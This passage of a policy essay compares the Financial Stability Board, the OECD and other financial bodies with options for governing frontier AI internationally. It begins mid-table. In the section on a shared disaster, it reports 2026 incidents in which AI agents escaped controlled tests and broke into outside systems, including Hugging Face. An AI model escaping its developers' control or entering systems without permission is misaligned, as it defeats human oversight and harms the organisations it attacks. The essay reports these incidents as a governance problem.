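| Named | By the leaders in Seoul, before it existed | By the G7, not the AI summits | By the G20 |
| Written task | A "shared ambition" | Monitor voluntary use of a code | An action plan with 15 parts |
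| Deadline | None | Cut-off dates for its own reviews | End of 2015 |
| Reports back | No duty to | Publishes reviews; no duty to the summits | To G20 ministers and leaders |
| Members can apply the result at home | The EU can; most others need the developer's consent | Companies decide for themselves | Tax authorities and parliaments can |

The OECD has a better-defined task on AI than the network does, but that task is to collect what companies report about themselves. The network's work is more rigorous, since its members have run the same tests and found one another's mistakes. Neither body meets the last criterion. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, made the general point on the same New Delhi panel as Cormann, saying, in Digital Watch's summary, that standards have little effect if no agency can enforce them.

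The last column shows that the OECD's work on tax differs from its work on AI mostly because of what leaders have asked for. The OECD doesn't check the answers OpenAI submits, but it helps governments review one another's tax practices every year. On tax, leaders gave it a plan with deadlines, and their own officials would apply the result. On AI, leaders asked it to track the use of a voluntary code.

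### One body to test and another to monitor

The two candidates have largely different strengths, so governments could use both. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies of international bodies, concludes that the choice of a single institution matters less than the jobs that need doing. Microsoft has an interest in light rules and fills in the Hiroshima form itself, but the point is sound. In finance, the Basel Committee and the FSB already divide the work.

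For AI, the institutes could agree on a method for testing whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack. An institute with access to a new model would run the test before release and give the detailed results to the developer and its own government. In its yearly Hiroshima report, the developer would name the institute, give the date of the test and say what it changed afterwards. The OECD would confirm those facts with the institute and publish a list of which developers had and had not been through a test, without needing to see the dangerous details.

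Bogen and colleagues already recommend part of this. They want companies to disclose whether an outsider has audited any of their claims and, if so, who did it, when, and what they found. The OECD could add that question to its form without a new mandate, but it would need one to confirm the answers, because its staff do not currently check the substance of what companies submit.

The OECD could also review governments, which would be closer to its tax work. It might report that a country's institute had tested five models but had no way to delay the release of one that failed. This would put pressure on the government, which can change the law, as well as on the company.

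Each of the two bodies could assume that the other was handling a problem, and an institute that depends on developers' goodwill might be reluctant to confirm that one of them had refused a test. Leaders would therefore have to say in writing who must report a refusal, and to whom. They would also have to decide who sets the threshold for an unacceptable result, because without a threshold a developer could do badly on a test, report it honestly and release the model anyway.

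## Whether the conditions of 2009 existed for AI

The G20 leaders handed work to the FSB under unusually favourable conditions, and only some of these were present for AI by late 2026. Several technical bodies existed, and a few governments had real legal power over AI developers. But no AI disaster had hurt all the main powers, there was no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, and neither the United States nor China wanted a common body to write the rules.

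### Proposals modelled on the FSB

Robert Fay, a former Bank of Canada official, proposed a "Digital Stability Board" in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. He and Rohinton Medhora, his colleague at a Canadian think tank, developed the idea in *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies* (2021), a brief for the Italian G20 presidency. They compared companies such as Facebook and Google to the big banks before 2008, which also worked across borders, followed their own rules and let few outsiders see how they operated. They dismissed the old Financial Stability Forum as a "talk shop" that nobody had to listen to, and wanted the G20 to create something stronger for technology from the start.

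The proposed board would copy much of the FSB's design. The G20 would set its objectives and receive its reports, a plenary would meet at least once a year, and working groups would have clear mandates. The board would coordinate standards, monitor whether countries applied them and look for new dangers. It would begin with technical standards, because several organisations were already writing these for AI and data but nobody coordinated them.

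Fay and Medhora also wanted regulators to see the platforms' data and algorithms, and wanted the companies to undergo peer review. They argued, correctly, that bank regulators already have this kind of access, but those regulators get it from national law. A digital board created by a G20 communiqué couldn't have demanded Facebook's records, just as the FSB can't demand a bank's.

They also attributed part of the FSB's success to open forums that include civil society. This overstates the FSB's openness, because banks and campaign groups have no seats in the Plenary and mostly take part by commenting on drafts.

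Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a broader proposal in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). They wanted a scientific panel like the one on climate change, an arrangement between the United States and China to limit the spread of dangerous systems, and a "Geotechnology Stability Board" to prevent or respond to AI crises. They modelled the board's purpose on the FSB's, and wanted it to reduce threats to global stability without stifling innovation. The board would have the support of national regulators and standard-setting bodies, and would deal directly with the largest technology companies.

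However, Suleyman and Bremmer gave the board a power that the FSB has never had. If somebody put an extremely dangerous model online, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. FSB members have not agreed to be bound by its standards, so they would be very unlikely to let it give them orders. Suleyman was running an AI company at the time, as the article discloses, and the plan would have included such companies in making the rules. He and Bremmer said that governments should keep the final veto.

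Christina Skinner, a legal scholar, was more cautious in her chapter of Microsoft's 2024 collection and didn't propose a new board. She identified four purposes of international financial bodies: to stop risky business from moving to countries with weaker rules, to share information, to build working relationships before a crisis, and to put pressure on countries that fall behind. All four would be useful for AI. Without international coordination, for example, a developer that faced strict testing in one country could do its riskiest work in another.

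Skinner also covers the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in the 1980s to fight money laundering. In one respect FATF may be a better model for AI than the Basel Committee, which regulates a single industry. FATF deals with one kind of danger wherever it appears, including in banks, property, art and crypto-assets. The danger that somebody uses AI to make a biological weapon also involves several industries, from the developer of the model to the laboratory that sells the materials. FATF's reviewers visit a country and ask for evidence that its measures work in practice. But Skinner notes that FATF has had more trouble than the Basel Committee in getting countries to comply, because they differ so much in capacity and willingness.

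She warned that special interests could capture these bodies, because they answer only weakly to parliaments and the public can't easily find out who works on a standard. The other two proposals would increase that risk by giving companies a place in the discussions.

In their Chatham House paper of March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues draw a lesson about timing from the FSB's history. They consider binding agreement on frontier AI close to impossible at present and want governments to prepare for a crisis that might make it possible. They compare the financial crisis with the COVID-19 pandemic and with WannaCry, ransomware that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in 2017.

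Wilkinson and colleagues think the response of 2008 succeeded because harm struck all the major economies, officials understood the cause, institutions already existed, and a few people had the authority to act quickly. The pandemic had the scale and urgency but not these advantages. Governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. So even Wilkinson and colleagues don't think a disaster is enough to produce such a response.

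### Five conditions

None of these writers sets out the argument from finance to AI step by step. It would be roughly that the G20 leaders could hand over the detailed work in 2009 because five conditions held, and that leaders can do the same for AI if those conditions hold there too. The entries in the table are judgements.

| Condition | Finance in 2009 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm struck the main powers together | Yes, in different forms | No |
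| The cause was understood and could be measured | Largely | For some incidents, but with no common measure of danger |
| National regulators had legal power over the firms | Yes for banks, less for other firms | In the EU and China, and partly in some US states |
| Technical bodies already existed | Yes | Yes, but most are new or have little power |
| The leading powers wanted a common body | Yes | No |

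### A shared disaster

Wilkinson and colleagues overstate how alike the major economies' troubles were when they write that all of them faced bank failures and frozen credit at the same time. Large banks failed or needed rescue in the United States, Britain and much of the euro area, but not in China, India or Canada, which suffered mainly through trade. China's exports fell by about 16 percent in 2009, and millions of migrant workers lost their jobs. The condition still held, because nearly every leader who came to Washington had losses at home and none of them could end the crisis alone.

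The closest thing to an AI crisis so far is a group of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* recounts that in July, agents from OpenAI escaped a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

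The incidents were alarming because well-funded developers had lost control of their own systems while trying to test them safely. But the known damage was limited to a few organisations. WannaCry did far more harm, costing Britain's health service £92 million and, by one estimate, $8 billion worldwide. Even WannaCry led to few new international rules, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a plan.

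The main powers also had no common loss to repair after the 2026 incidents. The models belonged to American companies, so the Chinese government could treat the incidents as an American problem, or even as a sign that its rivals were careless.

The incidents look more like the trouble in credit markets in the summer of 2007 than the collapse of 2008, though nobody knows whether a larger AI disaster will follow. Governments responded in 2007 by asking the FSF for a reform plan, which the G20 leaders later drew on. The AI summits had no meeting planned between February 2026 and June 2027, and no standing committee that could commission a plan in the meantime.

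AI could also cause a shared disaster through financial markets. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), a law firm's summary of Andrew Bailey's August letter to the G20, describes his concern about high prices for AI-related investments. AI companies and the big cloud providers have also invested in one another, so losses at one could spread to the others and across borders. A crash would hurt the United States, Europe and China together. But it would mainly give governments a reason to regulate investment and borrowing, which the FSB already covers. They would not learn from it whether a new model can help somebody attack a power grid.

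### Causes and measurement

In the autumn of 2008, regulators often couldn't tell which firms would bear the losses from the financial crisis, which is why the G20 later wanted central records of derivatives. But they broadly agreed that many banks had borrowed too much and held too little capital. They also shared a measure, the capital ratio, so they could negotiate over a number.

No comparable number exists for AI. If a model completes 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks and its successor completes 60 percent, the successor is probably more dangerous, but nobody can calculate how many more real attacks will succeed or what they will cost. The value of a safeguard is just as hard to measure. An extra billion dollars of capital absorbs an extra billion dollars of losses, whereas a new filter on a model may stop most attackers for a month and then very few once they learn to get around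 it.

Wilkinson and colleagues add that researchers are still learning how to interpret what happens inside AI models, and that companies carry out most evaluations themselves. Companies have commercial reasons not to disclose what their systems can do, and security reasons not to disclose their weaknesses.

Single incidents are easier to explain than general levels of risk. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and OpenAI published its own technical report. When a developer admits an accident and opens its records, governments have less to dispute than they did over the origin of COVID-19.

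A deliberate attack would be much harder to investigate than an accident that a company admits, because the attackers would hide and rival governments might blame each other. Such an accident would therefore be a better basis for cooperation than an attack that might have been an act of state.

### Legal power over developers

In 2009 bank supervisors could inspect a bank, order it to raise capital and, in many countries, close it. They had less power over hedge funds and derivatives dealers, and reform in those areas needed new laws.

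China has had rules for generative AI services since August 2023, and some providers must pass a security assessment before they offer a service to the public. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model and order its withdrawal from the EU market. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that governments lacked the legal authority to evaluate companies' models independently or compel disclosure. That claim was too broad when they made it and is now partly out of date.

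Two American states have passed laws on frontier AI developers. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, so at least one financial regulator will soon oversee frontier AI developers. Both laws allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

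These laws would help an international body obtain information. They would help it much less with enforcement, because neither gives the state a general power to hold back a model it considers dangerous. The laws may also not last, since President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to stop individual states from regulating AI.

The strongest regulatory powers over AI are also held outside the United States, where most leading developers have their headquarters and the federal government tests models by agreement with them. The EU can keep a model out of its own market, but it can't supervise how an American company trains the model or uses it internally in the United States. In banking, the country where a bank has its headquarters supervises the whole group, and other countries supervise the parts within their borders, so in 2009 European supervisors didn't have to make American banks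 safe through their branches in Frankfurt.

Wilkinson and colleagues also stress the difference in resources. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI institute, a tiny fraction of what the companies spend. But banks have always outspent their supervisors too. Supervisors cope because the law obliges banks to hand over their records and, in many countries, to pay for their own supervision. A legal duty to cooperate would therefore also solve part of the resource problem.

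### Technical bodies

AI comes closest to finance on this condition, the existence of bodies that could take over the work. At the time of the Bletchley Park summit, Britain had only just announced its AI safety institute, so leaders had little to hand work to. By late 2026 they could choose between the network of institutes, the OECD, the group behind the International AI Safety Report, and older organisations that write technical standards.

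Fay and Medhora argued for a new institution because the existing ones were busy and none covered the whole subject. They thought the rules would remain piecemeal if governments left the work to those institutions. Wilkinson and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the financial crisis, which mostly strengthened existing bodies. When the G20 leaders turned the FSF into the FSB, they partly created a new body and partly strengthened an existing one. This suggests that a body's age matters less than whether leaders are willing to give it more to do.

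An existing body isn't enough, though. Before the pandemic, WHO had nearly every country as a member, a large staff and rules for declaring an emergency, but governments still responded separately. The AI institutes have skilled testers but far fewer members than WHO, and most of the institutes have no power to act on what they find.

Wilkinson and colleagues would therefore give the institutes formal duties in a crisis, and they suggest that the network could host teams of experts ready to respond across borders. This is a sensible use of the institutes' skills. If an AI agent escaped from a developer in one country and attacked companies in five others, such a team could help the victims find out what had happened before diplomats had spoken to each other. But each government would need to decide in advance what its experts may share, particularly about models it treats as a national security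 matter.

### American and Chinese support

The United States and China both had reasons to want the FSB. The crisis had started in the United States, which needed other countries to tighten their rules too so that its banks would not lose business to foreign competitors. China wanted a say in the rules its banks would have to follow when they opened branches in New York or London.

Neither the United States nor China has such a clear reason to join a common body for AI. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States gains little from restricting its industry through an international agreement, because most of the companies are American and it can regulate them at home. They think China can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or reveal how it was trained. Bremmer and Suleyman had described the underlying problem in 2023,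 which is that each government fears the other will get ahead in AI more than it fears the technology itself.

In September 2026 the United States and China moved a little closer on AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The Chinese statement the next day used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

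Such a channel could be valuable in an emergency. If an AI agent from an American laboratory accidentally attacked a Chinese network, a quick and credible explanation might prevent Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. Wilkinson and colleagues had recommended such back-channels and compared them to the hotline between Moscow and Washington.

The hotline precedent is also a reason for patience. The hotline opened in 1963, but the United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree to limit their nuclear missiles until 1972. The AI dialogue is at an even earlier stage. The September 2026 announcement didn't assign work to any technical body, and the talks leave out Europe, India and everyone else who would have to apply a common standard.

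Bremmer reads the financial precedent more hopefully. *Technoprudentialism* (2023), published by his firm Eurasia Group, describes the bodies that watch over global finance as working "largely above normal politics and geopolitics". *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence*, published by another of his companies, GZERO Media, argues that the United States, China and Europe cooperate in the FSB despite their conflicts because finance is too important to let break.

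This is partly true. China has remained an active member of the FSB through years of trade disputes. But Russia's absence from FSB meetings and the pause in the board's climate work suggest that geopolitics affects the FSB, though less than it affects the G20.

The larger difficulty is that Washington and Beijing don't yet seem to fear AI accidents enough to let a common body decide how either country's companies test their models. Governments cooperate on finance because a collapse in one country damages banks in the others. They would cooperate on AI for the same reason if they thought a rival's accident threatened them too. The new incident channel suggests that Washington and Beijing accept, to some extent, that it does.

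### The FSB's own work on AI

The FSB has several things that a successor to the AI summits would need, including American and Chinese members and regular reporting to the G20. Its work on AI is therefore a good test of how much of AI policy a financial body can cover.

The FSB began with the use of AI by banks and other financial firms, and it had trouble even measuring that. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) quotes the FSB's November 2024 complaint about a "scarcity of consistent, representative data on AI usage". Authorities knew even less about firms they regulate lightly or not at all.

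On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published 12 draft practices for financial firms that adopt AI. The first four are about governance, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) notes the "pivotal role" they give to boards and senior managers. The next six cover risks throughout the development and use of an AI system, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The last two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers.

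For example, a bank might want to use an AI model from an American company to help decide who gets a mortgage. Under practices like these, its board would decide whether to use AI for that purpose. Its staff would test the model before use and keep checking it afterwards, and the bank would need a plan in case the supplier failed or withdrew the model. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advised financial firms to keep a central inventory of the AI they use. This is a reasonable first step because a bank can't manage systems it doesn't know it has.

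The Financial Stability Board took comments until 22 July and planned to publish the final report in October. The report was also meant to be a "US G20 deliverable", a phrase quoted in RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* (2026). So the American presidency had a use for the FSB's advice on AI even though it wanted less regulation, perhaps because the practices leave firms considerable freedom.

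Orrick (2026), another law firm, reports that the FSB didn't intend the practices as an international standard and didn't develop them to address the risks of frontier models, although some of them would help a bank respond to those risks. The consultation text, the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), repeats that the FSB's decisions are not binding. Skadden still expects the practices to influence supervisors. That is plausible, since the officials who sit on the FSB can use them when they next examine a bank.

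Bailey went further in his 28 August letter to the G20 finance ministers. He told them that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). His most immediate concern was that frontier models could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks. Many banks depend on the same few technology suppliers, so an attack on one supplier could damage confidence in the whole system.

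He asked banks to prepare for more known weaknesses in their software and less time to fix them. According to Wealth Professional, he warned that this pace could itself cause failures if firms can't test their repairs safely. He also wanted banks to be able to rebuild essential systems from "bare metal", or empty machines, after a serious attack.

Bailey also wrote that many countries had no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of frontier models. According to Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026), he thought that supporting the safe release of models "on a global basis" should be a priority. This is a striking request from the head of a financial body, because banks' preparations cannot fully make up for a dangerous model that anyone can use.

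The FSB can't carry out that request itself. Its members supervise banks, so they can demand stronger defences from them when the FSB asks. But to secure the safe release of AI models, a finance minister has to persuade colleagues in other ministries who weren't at the meeting. The Financial Stability Board (2026) said that it was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise", neither of which includes the power to make OpenAI or Anthropic delay a model.

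In April 2026, Canada's banking supervisor issued a bulletin on frontier AI that named Anthropic's Mythos model and tied its advice to existing guidelines on cyber risk, resilience and outside suppliers. The supervisor can insist that a Canadian bank prepare for an attack by such a model, but it has no say over when Anthropic releases one.

Financial regulators could gain some influence over AI developers through the banks they supervise. If regulators required banks to buy AI only from companies that had let outsiders test their models, developers would have a commercial reason to agree to tests. The EU already lets financial regulators oversee technology suppliers on which many banks depend. But this approach would cover only the models that banks buy, so it would not affect models that developers use internally or stop criminals from using untested ones.

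### Waiting for a crisis

A critic could reasonably object that the comparison teaches the wrong lesson. If governments conclude that they can't agree on anything about AI until it causes a crisis like that of 2008, they may do nothing until one comes. Bremmer and Suleyman argued in 2023 that AI governance has to prevent harm, because some of it could be impossible to reverse. After 2008, governments could put new money into banks, and most economies eventually recovered, but governments could not bring back people killed in a pandemic that someone had designed with the help of AI.

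Wilkinson and colleagues largely accept the point. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" and would prefer governments to agree before anything goes wrong. Since they don't expect that, they want officials to draft agreements now and keep them ready. A draft would settle the scope, main obligations and wording, with separate parts that governments could choose between depending on the crisis. Governments could also agree in advance on "red lines", such as a certain level of AI help with designing a biological weapon, that would trigger emergency measures.

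Their evidence doesn't prove that agreement has to wait for a disaster. They chose three crises and studied what followed, which can't show how often governments cooperate without one. In one of their own examples, an American-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases that warm the climate, was ready for years before countries adopted it in Kigali in 2016. They adopted it because their political positions had moved close enough together, not because of a disaster. Similarly, the OECD's tax project grew out of years of public anger and strained budgets. Both cases suggest that a good draft can also be useful in calmer times.

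The FSF's plan of April 2008 is the best argument for preparation, because it was ready five months before the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. It didn't prevent the crisis, which is a warning that a plan is not a substitute for action. Governments could easily draft an AI agreement, fail to act on it and still feel that they had dealt with the problem.

Preparation also affects which countries have a say. Poorer countries had little influence over the financial rules that followed 2008, partly because a small group of institutions did the work quickly. If governments draft an AI agreement before a disaster, they have time to include countries such as Kenya and Indonesia. In the week after one, the countries with the most powerful models would probably write the text and present it to the rest.

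A crisis could also make cooperation worse. Many governments kept vaccines for their own people during the pandemic, even though they all wanted it to end. The American restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 already shut out allies who wanted to test it and prepare their defences. After a serious attack, the pressure to restrict access would be much stronger, so any rules for sharing access in an emergency would need to exist beforehand.
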